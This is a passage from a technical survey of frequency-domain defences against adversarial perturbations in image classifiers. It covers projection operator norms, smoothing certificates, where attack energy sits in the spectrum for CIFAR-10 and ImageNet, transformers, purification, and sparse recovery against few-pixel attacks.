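Such jumps are rarer for small perturbations, but on average they cancel the benefit of rounding. If an image coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbouring multiples of the step q, a shift of size a smaller than q has probability a/q of changing the rounded value, which moves the decoded value by q. The average change is therefore a, and the average squared change is qa, which is larger than a². Quantisation suppresses a perturbation where the image's coefficients are close to zero, as they usually are at high frequencies. Where the coefficients are large compared with q, it preserves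 the perturbation on average but adds variation around that average.

Coarser quantisation steps would remove more of the low frequencies, but most of the image's energy is there. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) identifies this as a limit of plain JPEG, because quantisation strong enough to remove low-frequency perturbations also lowers the image quality and makes the original class harder to recover.

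### The longest perturbation that a projection lets through

For a fixed projection, a single number describes the worst case under an L∞ budget:

$$\|P\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|e\|_\infty\le1}\|Pe\|_2 .$$

This is the operator norm of P from L∞ to L2. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) uses it to measure a projection's robustness, because the farthest an attacker with budget η can move the projected image is η‖P‖∞→2.

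The norm of a projection onto k dimensions always lies between √k and √n. Perturbations of ±1 per pixel with random signs keep an average energy of k after projection, so at least one of them keeps a length of √k or more. The upper bound holds because a perturbation that changes each of the n pixels by at most 1 has length at most √n, and projecting it can't make it longer.

A low-pass filter P that preserves mean brightness leaves a constant image unchanged, so if e equals 1 at every pixel, then Pe = e, which has length √n. Every such filter therefore has the largest possible norm, however few coefficients it keeps. For a 28 × 28 digit, the norm is 28 whether the filter keeps 40 coefficients or all 784.

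Dropping the constant coefficient would change the norm only slightly. The norm also equals the largest ‖v‖₁ among images v of length one in the kept subspace. The lowest horizontal cosine alone has ‖v‖₁ ≈ 0.90√n, and combining the first three odd horizontal cosines into a pattern that is roughly half light and half dark raises this to about 0.97√n. A single pixel has ‖v‖₁ = 1. An L∞ budget therefore allows perturbations with the greatest L2 length along patterns that spread evenly over the image, including the low-frequency patterns that represent photographs with few coefficients.

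A perturbation with a large norm isn't necessarily harmful, though. For example, uniform brightening doesn't change the output of a linear classifier whose weights sum to zero. For a given classifier, ‖Pw‖₁ is more informative than the perturbation's norm.

### From operator norms to certificates

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer can't change anywhere within a stated distance of an image. It applies to every attacker who stays within that distance, whatever they know about the defence. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, combine the operator norm with randomised smoothing, a method for obtaining L2 certificates. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If p_A is the probability of that answer and p_B the probability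 of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for every L2 perturbation shorter than

$$r_2=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the method needs no change to the underlying classifier. In practice the probabilities come from a finite sample, so *Position* (2025) writes the radius with a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B.

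A larger σ gives a larger radius, but the noise can obscure the image. Projecting onto k of the n dimensions reduces the noise's length from about σ√n to about σ√k, so the classifier can tolerate a σ up to √(n/k) times larger. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, keeping 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel. They chose the dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the data.

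The theory allowed 2.26 times as much noise. The best results came at half that factor, which raised σ by only 13%, but the noise left after projection was half as long as the full noise in the earlier method by Salman and colleagues. When each method certified at least 35% of images at an L2 radius of 1.0, clean accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% without it. The earlier method did better at very small radii because the projection reduces accuracy somewhat.

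The operator norm converts such a radius into an L∞ radius. If the classifier sees an image only through P, then an L∞ perturbation of size η has the same effect as an L2 perturbation no longer than η‖P‖∞→2. Therefore

$$r_\infty\ge\frac{r_2}{\|P\|_{\infty\to2}} .$$

When P keeps the constant image, this is r₂/√n, the same as without a projection. Awasthi and colleagues obtain smaller norms by applying the L∞ budget to DCT coefficients instead of pixels. The constant image is then a single coefficient, so keeping it no longer raises the norm to √n. Keeping 200 coefficients of a channel would give a norm of exactly √200, or about 14.1, the smallest possible for 200 dimensions.

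They instead fitted the subspace to the data with a method that favours directions with few large DCT coefficients. Computing the norm of such a subspace exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and a search that finds merely a strong perturbation would understate it. A certificate needs an upper bound. For positive weights α₁, …, α_n that add up to n, let D be the diagonal matrix of the weights and λ the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2) P D^(−1/2). For any e with entries between −1 and 1,

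$$\|Pe\|^2=e^{\mathsf T}Pe\le\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i e_i^2\le\lambda n .$$

Equal weights give λ = 1 and the uninformative bound √n. The algorithm repeatedly raises the weights of the coordinates that exceed their limit, and every set of weights it produces gives a valid bound. The best bound of this type is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the true norm.

On CIFAR-10, the certified norms for the three channels were between 17.39 and 17.51, compared with √1,024 = 32. The norm for all three together was 30.22 instead of 55.42, so the same L2 radius gave an L∞ radius about 1.8 times as large. Certified accuracy was higher in the DCT basis than with the earlier method across the training settings tested.

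This guarantee about coefficients doesn't carry over well to pixels. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the L2 radius is 1, the DCT certificate covers changes of up to 0.033 in every coefficient. Brightening a channel uniformly by b changes its constant coefficient by 32b, so the certificate covers uniform brightening only up to b = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. The same L2 radius, applied directly to pixels, covers every change of up to 1/√n = 0.018 per pixel, or 4.6 grey levels.

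Awasthi and colleagues argue for limiting a perturbation's DCT coefficients because such limits match what people notice. They added random perturbations to a few DCT coefficients of CIFAR-10 pictures, keeping each pixel within 0.09 of its original value. Changes concentrated in one coefficient were plainly visible, and they became harder to see as the same energy was spread over more coefficients. This is a reasonable case for limiting both pixel changes and DCT coefficients, as the paper suggests, but an attacker bound only by a pixel limit can still put the whole perturbation into the constant coefficient or a broad wave.

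## Which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy

Deleting coefficients removes most of a perturbation only if most of its energy lies in the deleted frequencies. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some measure the spectra of perturbations from ordinary attacks, which shows where attacks put their energy when they can use any frequency. Others restrict attacks to certain frequencies and count how often they still succeed, which shows where an attacker could put the energy if a defence made it worthwhile.

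### The evidence for high frequencies

Convolutional networks can use image detail that people barely see. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 pictures into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. It shows eight test pictures for which a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, labels the nearly invisible high-frequency part correctly but mislabels the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. If a prediction depends on invisible detail, an attacker can change the prediction by changing that detail.

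They also prove a small theorem about this. Suppose a network labels an image correctly but gives its low-frequency part a different label. The low-frequency part is then an adversarial example, and its distance from the original is the size of the part removed. If the perturbation budget exceeds that distance, the network can't be both accurate and robust on that image. The theorem is correct, but the budget has to be large enough to remove all the fine detail at once, which in a busy photograph can be far more than attackers are normally allowed.

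Wang and colleagues tested the link between high frequencies and attacks most directly by smoothing the filters in the network's first layer, which makes the network less sensitive to high frequencies. They didn't measure the spectra of the perturbations themselves. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, reached 40.3% under the same attack with a clean accuracy of 70.7%. Smoothing one layer doesn't remove all sensitivity to high frequencies, but 8.6% is low if that sensitivity is the main weakness.

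In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attacked every test image with projected gradient descent, subtracted the clean image to isolate the perturbation, and averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient over the successful attacks. They appear to have used CIFAR-10, the only dataset for which they report an adversarially trained network.

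Perturbations against the ordinarily trained network, a Wide ResNet, were about equally strong at every frequency. Yin and colleagues describe them as more high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose spectrum falls steeply as frequency rises. Three quarters of all coefficients lie above half the maximum frequency in at least one direction, so a flat spectrum has three quarters of its energy there. The case for truncation depends on the assumption that perturbations are spread evenly, which holds for this network and this attack.

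Perturbations against the adversarially trained network instead had a spectrum like that of natural images, with most of their energy at low frequencies. A filter that kept the image would therefore have kept most of the attack.

Even the ordinary network, whose adversarial perturbations have a flat spectrum, is vulnerable at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues added single Fourier waves with an L2 norm of 4 to 1,000 test images and found the ordinary network highly sensitive to all but the very lowest frequencies. The test is coarse, because that norm is more than twice what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. But the waves were not fitted to the image or the network, and an attacker can combine many of them. The paper concludes that errors should be easy to find by searching the low frequencies.

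### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Guo and colleagues had already done that search on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, restricted to the lowest DCT frequencies of the whole image. The last column of the table converts their mean squared errors into root-mean-square changes per pixel.

| Frequencies the attack may use | Dimensions | Success rate | Average change |
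|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 grey levels |
| Lowest eighth in each direction | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 grey levels |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 grey levels |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 grey levels |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image and needed a perturbation only about 1.6 times as long. For a linear classifier with weights w, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has a length proportional to 1/‖w‖, or to 1/‖Pw‖ if the attacker can use only the frequencies that P keeps. If the weights were spread evenly over all frequencies, keeping 1/64 of them would make the shortest perturbation eight times as long. A factor of 1.6 implies that the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies held about 40% of ‖w‖². A deep network isn't linear, so this is only an estimate, but 40% is far more than the 1/64 that an even spread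 would give.

Guo and colleagues added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 images. The noise changed the network's answer most often when they confined it to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when they spread it over all frequencies. This is consistent with the linear estimate, which predicts that, with 40% of ‖w‖² in 1/64 of the dimensions, the confined noise moves the classifier's score about five times as far as the spread noise.

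The concentration also helps attackers who see only the model's output label. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original by trial and error. Restricting its trial steps to low frequencies cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. The restricted attack also got past JPEG compression without using any knowledge of the compression, while the unrestricted version made no progress.

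An attack in a smaller space might do better simply because there is less to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by comparing equally large sets of low, middle, high and randomly chosen DCT frequencies. One setting kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 coefficients in each colour channel, about 18%. They used the momentum iterative method, a repeated-gradient-step attack that had won a 2017 competition on ImageNet attacks and defences. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success, and by up to 32/255 when the goal was one particular wrong label.

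Attacks restricted to low frequencies worked better than attacks restricted to any of the other three sets in every comparison, so the size of the search space doesn't explain their advantage. Compared with the unrestricted attack, the low-frequency attack did worse against NASNet, an ordinarily trained network. Against an adversarially trained network, it did better when the attacker had a single step or had to produce one particular label, but not when the attacker had ten steps and any misclassification counted as success.

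Restricting perturbations to low frequencies helped attacks most against the competition's four best defences, each of which cleans the image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The perturbations came from attacks on the network alone, without the cleaning step. Even so, the low-frequency perturbations fooled the winning defence, which uses a trained denoiser, as often as they fooled the network without the denoiser.

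Sharma and colleagues report that low-frequency perturbations were visible at a budget of 16/255, although the objects stayed recognisable. Guo and colleagues found theirs imperceptible, but those changed each pixel by only about two grey levels on average. Visibility seems to depend at least as much on the budget as on the frequency, and a broad pattern of 16 grey levels is hard to hide.

### CIFAR-10 is the exception

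Sharma and colleagues repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 to attack an adversarially trained network that misclassifies 12.9% of clean images. This time, restricting the perturbation's frequencies made the attack weaker.

| Lowest frequencies allowed | Share of coefficients | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% |
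| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

A 32 × 32 picture may be too small to have a rich spectrum. The attack's success declines gently, though, since a quarter of the coefficients preserved most of it. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are mostly low-frequency.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) study the contrast between the two datasets in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller collection drawn from ImageNet. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two. For each dataset, they averaged the DCT of the gradient with respect to the perturbation, which shows the frequencies where a change most affects the output.

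On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network was most sensitive at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved the sensitivity towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the ordinarily trained networks were already most sensitive at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the sensitivity further in that range. The pattern held with an L2 budget and with VGG-16, an older network design. It also held for networks trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, so the number of pixels can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result.

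The results of attacks confined to a single frequency matched the gradients. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the ordinary network, while low-frequency attacks worked better against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training reduced the damage at every frequency but left the ranking of the frequencies about the same.

Maiya and colleagues connect this to what the networks learn from each dataset. They numbered the 64 frequencies of the 8 × 8 DCT from lowest to highest and trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted some of these frequencies. Deleting 90% of the lowest sixteen lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest sixteen had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. Evidently, networks trained on CIFAR-10 get useful information from high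 frequencies, and networks trained on ImageNet depend much more on the low ones.

The paper also criticises the inference that made the high-frequency view popular, which was that perturbations must be high-frequency because blurring and JPEG compression stopped some early attacks. Nobody can run the opposite test, because deleting the low frequencies destroys the image along with the perturbation. Much of the early evidence also came from CIFAR-10, the only one of the three datasets where the conclusion is roughly right.

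### Why perturbations follow the classifier

The mechanism behind these results is fairly simple. Adding a small amount a of the pattern ψ_j to an image changes the loss by approximately

$$a\;\nabla_x L\cdot\psi_j ,$$

so the gradient's coefficient at frequency j measures how sensitive the classifier is to that frequency. Under an L2 budget, the most damaging small perturbation points along the gradient and has exactly its spectrum. An L∞ attack uses only the gradient's signs, which blurs the correspondence. The signs of a single wave, for example, form a square wave with 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the remaining 19% at odd multiples of it. L∞ perturbations therefore tend to have more high-frequency energy than the sensitivity behind them.

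Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, define a network's sensitivity using this Fourier transform of the gradient, and find that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the perturbations. It compared an ordinary network with one biased towards low frequencies, and found that the perturbations against the biased network were more concentrated at low frequencies.

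A hypothetical classifier with two inputs shows why training can make a classifier more sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones. Suppose the low-frequency coefficient of an image averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The high-frequency coefficient averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The high-frequency coefficient holds 0.6% of the energy but separates the classes better. If both coefficients are Gaussian and independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the low frequency and 40 for the high one.

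Suppose an attacker can move the two coefficients by a total length of 0.2 and knows the classifier's weights. The first column of the table describes the classifier that is most accurate on clean images. The second describes the one that is most accurate under this attack, which is the goal of adversarial training. The third describes a classifier whose inputs pass through a low-pass filter.

| | Best on clean images | Best under attack | Behind a low-pass filter |
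|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency weight, if the low one is 1 | 40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9% | 80% | 79% |
| Share of the attack's energy at the high frequency | 99.9% | 24% | 0% |
| Accuracy after a shift of 1 in the low coefficient, towards the other class | 96% | 52% | 50% |

The perturbation against the first classifier is almost purely high-frequency because that classifier gives a large weight to the weak, reliable high-frequency coefficient, which an attacker can reverse with a small change. Once training or a filter removes that weight, the attacker perturbs the low frequency instead. The perturbation spectrum measured against one classifier therefore does not predict the spectrum of an attack on its successor.

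In this example, the filter defends well because the one remaining coefficient is strong compared with the budget. Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that the filter protects ordinary ImageNet networks less well. They are sensitive to many low-frequency patterns at once, and an attacker who combines those patterns needs only about two grey levels per pixel.

*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found the same shift towards low frequencies in measurements on trained networks. It compared the DCT energy of perturbations against two networks trained on ImageNet, one ordinarily and one adversarially. The perturbations against the adversarially trained network contained more low-frequency energy. The paper suggests that attackers can exploit this by using an adversarially trained network to generate low-frequency perturbations.

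### Resisting noise and resisting fog

The last row of the table has a real counterpart. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which is the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common types of damage applied at five strengths. Random noise is strong at high frequencies compared with photographs, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The next table gives accuracies averaged over the five strengths.

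| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Low-pass filter in front | 92.4% | 74.5% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

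Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points and lowered accuracy on fog by 18. Adversarial training and low-pass filtering also raised accuracy on shot noise and lowered it on fog, but by smaller amounts. The adversarially trained network's accuracy also fell on clean images, by about half as much as on fog, so the change in frequency can't account for all of the drop on fog.

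On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also tested a network that received only the higher frequencies. It was more accurate than the ordinary network on fog (64.6% compared with 57.2%) and less accurate on Gaussian noise (39.8% compared with 44.9%). A low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog to 40.3%.

Their explanation is that training with noise teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, so disturbing the low ones does more damage. If a defence discards high frequencies, some of the robustness it gains against perturbations is therefore offset by lower robustness to weather and lighting, which routinely affect outdoor cameras even without an attacker.

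Yin and colleagues tried the reverse remedy, training a network on low-frequency noise with the same average spectrum as fog, but its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because the low frequencies contain the image itself. Fog also differs from noise with the same spectrum in the phases of its waves, which give it its smooth, coherent shape.

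Maiya and colleagues cite this as a claim that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't protect against them, and report the opposite. Networks they trained on attacks confined to one band of frequencies resisted attacks in that band, even when it was the lowest. The two results are compatible, because the network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise did become more robust to single low-frequency waves and only handled real fog worse.

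When Maiya and colleagues weighted adversarial training towards low frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, robust accuracy mostly rose but clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply, because the training no longer covered the high frequencies that matter for that dataset.

The trade-off doesn't always hold, however. AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, beat ordinary training on all but one of the 15 types of damage. Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast transformations from the mixture, so the network had not trained on the changes used in those tests. They didn't report AutoAugment's accuracy under adversarial attack, though, and resistance to random damage is weak evidence of resistance to worst-case perturbations.

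### Transformers, vision-language models and purification

The experiments so far date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly used convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) with several convolutional networks. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent at 8/255, passed the attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width and measured accuracy at each width.

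With a narrow filter, the convolutional networks did about equally well on attacked and clean pictures, since both were equally blurred. As the filter widened, accuracy on attacked pictures rose to around 40%, then fell to zero. For the transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The perturbations against transformers therefore acted partly through the low frequencies, which a defence has to keep.

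Part of this difference may come from image size. Transformers with 16 × 16 patches usually take inputs much larger than 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarging a small picture moves its original detail towards the low end of the frequency range. The attacks also did not account for the filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively protect convolutional networks, but their peak of 40% is an upper limit on how well this defence would do against an attacker who adapts to it. Guo and colleagues' results imply that such an attacker would do considerably better.

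There is less evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many use an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and attackers can use perturbations made against CLIP to mislead commercial models. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) examines, in vision-language models, the older observation that low-frequency features are more robust than high-frequency ones.

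Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, argue that misalignment between coarse and fine detail explains the failures of vision-language models better than dependence on low frequencies alone. They tested ordinary alterations, not attacks. Shifting an image sideways, with the pixels that leave one edge returning at the other, changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer in 6.2% of trials, and at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of the images. Such a shift alters only the phases of the Fourier coefficients, not their magnitudes, so a defence that examines or restores magnitudes would not detect it.

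A perturbation's spectrum also depends on how the attacker builds it. Yin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the statistics of perturbations are not well defined for this reason. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, adjusts the compact code from which a decoder network produces the image, rather than the pixels themselves. Its perturbations lie close to zero frequency and follow the outlines of objects, while attacks on pixels leave broader high-frequency texture. The decoder has learned to produce images, so its changes have an image-like spectrum.

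Purification methods try to regenerate a clean image from the attacked one, usually with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Some now treat low and high frequencies differently. *MANI-Pure* (2025) is based on the observation that perturbations barely affect low-frequency magnitudes but disturb the phases at all frequencies. At each step, it takes the low-frequency magnitudes from the attacked image and the high-frequency magnitudes from the image being generated, and it keeps the low-frequency phases close to those of the attacked image.

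The observation depends partly on how researchers measure the change to the image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses the percentage change in each magnitude, because image magnitudes follow a power law. With a 1/f² power spectrum, magnitudes fall as 1/f, so a perturbation that is equally strong at every frequency causes a percentage change about 100 times larger at 100 cycles per image than at one. The percentage is a sensible guide to which parts of the image survive, but it doesn't show which parts of the perturbation fool the classifier, because a small percentage of a large low-frequency coefficient can still be a large change. A perturbation confined to low frequencies would change the magnitudes that the purifier copies from the attacked image.

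## Recovering a sparse image after some pixels have been changed

An L0 attacker can alter only a limited number of pixels but can change each of them by any amount. The perturbation is therefore sparse in the pixel basis, while the clean image is approximately sparse in a basis of waves. Bafna and colleagues based their defence on these two facts. They look for a few waves and a few altered pixels that together reproduce the observed image, and they give the classifier only the waves.

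### One extreme pixel

Changing one pixel by an amount a changes each basis pattern's coefficient by a times the pattern's value at that pixel. On average over pixel positions, a fixed set of k of the n coefficients receives k/n of the energy a². This share is small, but a has no upper limit, so the error that remains after projecting onto those k coefficients can be arbitrarily large.

A row of 16 pixels that all have brightness 0.5 has a constant coefficient of 2 and 15 zero coefficients, so the top-1 projection reproduces it exactly. If an attacker raises the first pixel by 4, the constant coefficient grows to 3, and the projection returns a row with brightness 0.75. If the attacker raises it by 40 instead, the constant coefficient grows to 12, but the lowest-frequency half-wave now has a coefficient of 14.1. The projection then deletes the constant coefficient and keeps only the half-wave,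 which comes entirely from the attack.

Ordinary image files don't allow such values, though. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a 28 × 28 digit can move a DCT coefficient by at most 0.07, so an attacker must change many pixels to do the same damage. Changing thirty pixels can move a single coefficient by up to 2.1. The 40 largest coefficients of the stylised digit 1 from earlier have a root-mean-square size of about 1.1, so a shift of 2.1 can easily change which ones are kept.

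### Iterative hard thresholding

The recovery algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, maintains two estimates. One is a list x̂ of the clean image's coefficients, and the other is a list e of the changes to its pixels. Both start at zero. Write y for the observed image, W for the DCT and H_k for the operation that keeps the k largest entries of a list and sets the others to zero. Each pass computes

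$$\hat x_{\text{new}}=H_k\big(W(y-e_{\text{old}})\big),\qquad e_{\text{new}}=H_t\big(y-W^{-1}\hat x_{\text{old}}\big).$$

To update x̂, the defender subtracts the suspected changes from the observed image, takes the DCT of the result and keeps the k largest coefficients. To update e, the defender subtracts the current reconstruction from the observed image and keeps the t largest differences as the suspected changes. After a fixed number of passes, the inverse DCT turns x̂ back into an image. The defender chooses k and t, and choosing t means guessing how many pixels the attacker will change.

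The first pass subtracts nothing, so its image is the plain top-k projection, and later passes correct that image. With k = t = 1, the passes for the row whose first pixel rose by 4 are as follows.

| Pass | Estimated brightness (true value 0.5) | Estimated change to the first pixel (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 4.500 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 3.750 |
| 3 | 0.516 | 4.031 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 3.984 |
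| 5 | 0.501 | 4.002 |

The error in the brightness shrinks by a factor of 16 every two passes. An error b in the brightness causes an equal and opposite error in the estimated change. That error affects only one pixel, so averaging over all 16 pixels in the next pass reduces it to b/16. When the first pixel rises by 40, the first pass keeps the wrong wave, but the algorithm still converges to 0.5. It identifies the altered pixel from the start, because no wave of that strength is as tall at any one pixel as the change.

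### Few waves and few pixels can't imitate each other

The proof generalizes this observation. Let c be a constant such that no basis pattern has an entry larger than √(c/n) in magnitude. For the DFT, c = 1. For the DCT of a d × d image, the largest entry is 2/d and n = d², so c = 4.

Now take a picture p made of k waves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, none of its pixels can exceed √(ck/n)·‖p‖, so any t of its pixels together hold at most a fraction ckt/n of its energy. If that fraction is small, a sum of k waves can't concentrate on t pixels. For any perturbation e of t pixels, it follows that

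$$\Big|\,\|p+e\|^2-\|p\|^2-\|e\|^2\Big|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{ckt}{n}}\;\|p\|\,\|e\|\le\sqrt{\frac{ckt}{n}}\;\big(\|p\|^2+\|e\|^2\big).$$

The picture and the perturbation are therefore nearly at right angles. This is a version of the restricted isometry property, the standard tool of compressive sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from incomplete or corrupted measurements. A reviewer of Bafna and colleagues' paper found it interesting that they had proved the property for a fixed matrix, since proofs usually concern random ones.

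Near-orthogonality makes the decomposition unique when k and t are small enough. If two different pairs of a k-wave picture and a t-pixel perturbation added up to the same observed image, the difference between the two pictures would contain at most 2k waves and would be zero outside 2t pixels. By the same count, such a difference can exist only if 4ckt/n is at least 1. If 4ckt/n is less than 1, only one pair fits the image, and a suitable algorithm could find it.

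Recovery is impossible when the product kt is too large. For example, a black 28 × 28 image with one white row has 28 nonzero pixels and, because the row is constant from left to right, at most 28 nonzero DCT coefficients. If a defender allows for 28 coefficients and 28 altered pixels, so that kt = 28 × 28 = n, no algorithm can determine whether the row is the original image or an attack on a black one.

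### The theorem and its missing condition

Near-orthogonality also explains why the passes converge. Each pass compares the true image with an old estimate and a new one, which may involve three different sets of k waves and t pixels. The proof therefore needs the property for 3k waves and 3t pixels. In Dhaliwal and Hambrook's version, with the constants worked out, the error left by the starting estimate shrinks on every pass by a factor of at most

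$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{27\,ckt}{n}} .$$

If ρ is below 1, enough passes bring the recovered coefficients as close as desired to the bound

$$\|\hat x_{\text{recovered}}-\hat x_{\text{head}}\|\le\tau\,\|\hat x_{\text{tail}}\|,\qquad \tau=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sqrt{1+2\sqrt{ckt/n}}}{1-\rho}.$$

The head and tail here are those of the clean image. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so making the altered pixels more extreme only makes the algorithm run a few more passes. The remaining error depends on how sparse the clean image was, and is zero if that image was exactly k-sparse.

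Bafna and colleagues state a sharper result, that the error in each coefficient is at most a constant times √(t/n)·‖x̂_tail‖. The idea is that the errors left in e occupy at most 2t pixels, too few to shift any single coefficient far. Dhaliwal and Hambrook obtain essentially the same bound in the same way. This argument bounds the errors only before the final step, which selects the k largest coefficients and can still swap two nearly equal ones.

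Dhaliwal and Hambrook also noticed that the published theorem lacks a necessary hypothesis, t = O(n/k), meaning that t can be at most some constant times n/k. Bafna and colleagues include this condition in the lemma from which they derive the theorem, but seem to have dropped it from the theorem by accident. Without it the theorem can't be true, because an attacker with t = n could replace the whole image. The bright row shows that the condition has the right form, because recovery can already be impossible once k and t both reach √n.

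### The guarantee at the size of a digit

The notation O(n/k) hides the constant, and for small images the constant decides everything. Bafna and colleagues kept k = 40 coefficients of a digit, which preserve enough of the strokes for a classifier. With n = 784 and c = 4, even a single altered pixel gives

$$\frac{27\,ckt}{n}=\frac{27\times4\times40\times1}{784}\approx5.5 ,$$

which is well above the limit of 1. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove two further results for L0 attacks. One is a weaker bound for iterative hard thresholding, which requires only that 8ckt/n be below 1. The other applies basis pursuit to waves and altered pixels together and requires that

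$$\theta=\frac{\sqrt{k+t}}{1-\sqrt{ckt/n}}\sqrt{\frac{c\max(k,t)}{n}}<1 .$$

| Result | Quantity that must be below 1 | Its value for k = 40, t = 1 | Largest k allowed for one altered pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding, main bound | 27ckt/n | 5.5 | 7 |
| Thresholding, weaker bound | 8ckt/n | 1.6 | 24 |
| Basis pursuit | θ | 5.3 | 10 |

None of the three covers even one changed pixel. The weaker thresholding bound would be of little use even if it did, because it allows an error of at least twice the length of the perturbation, while leaving the image unrepaired gives an error of only that length. With the DFT, where c = 1, the weaker condition covers one or two changed pixels, but the main condition still fails at 1.4.

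With k = 40, 30 altered pixels fall under the main bound only if the image is larger than 360 × 360 pixels and still needs no more than 40 DCT coefficients. A digit enlarged to that size might come close to meeting this condition, but a photograph would need far more coefficients.

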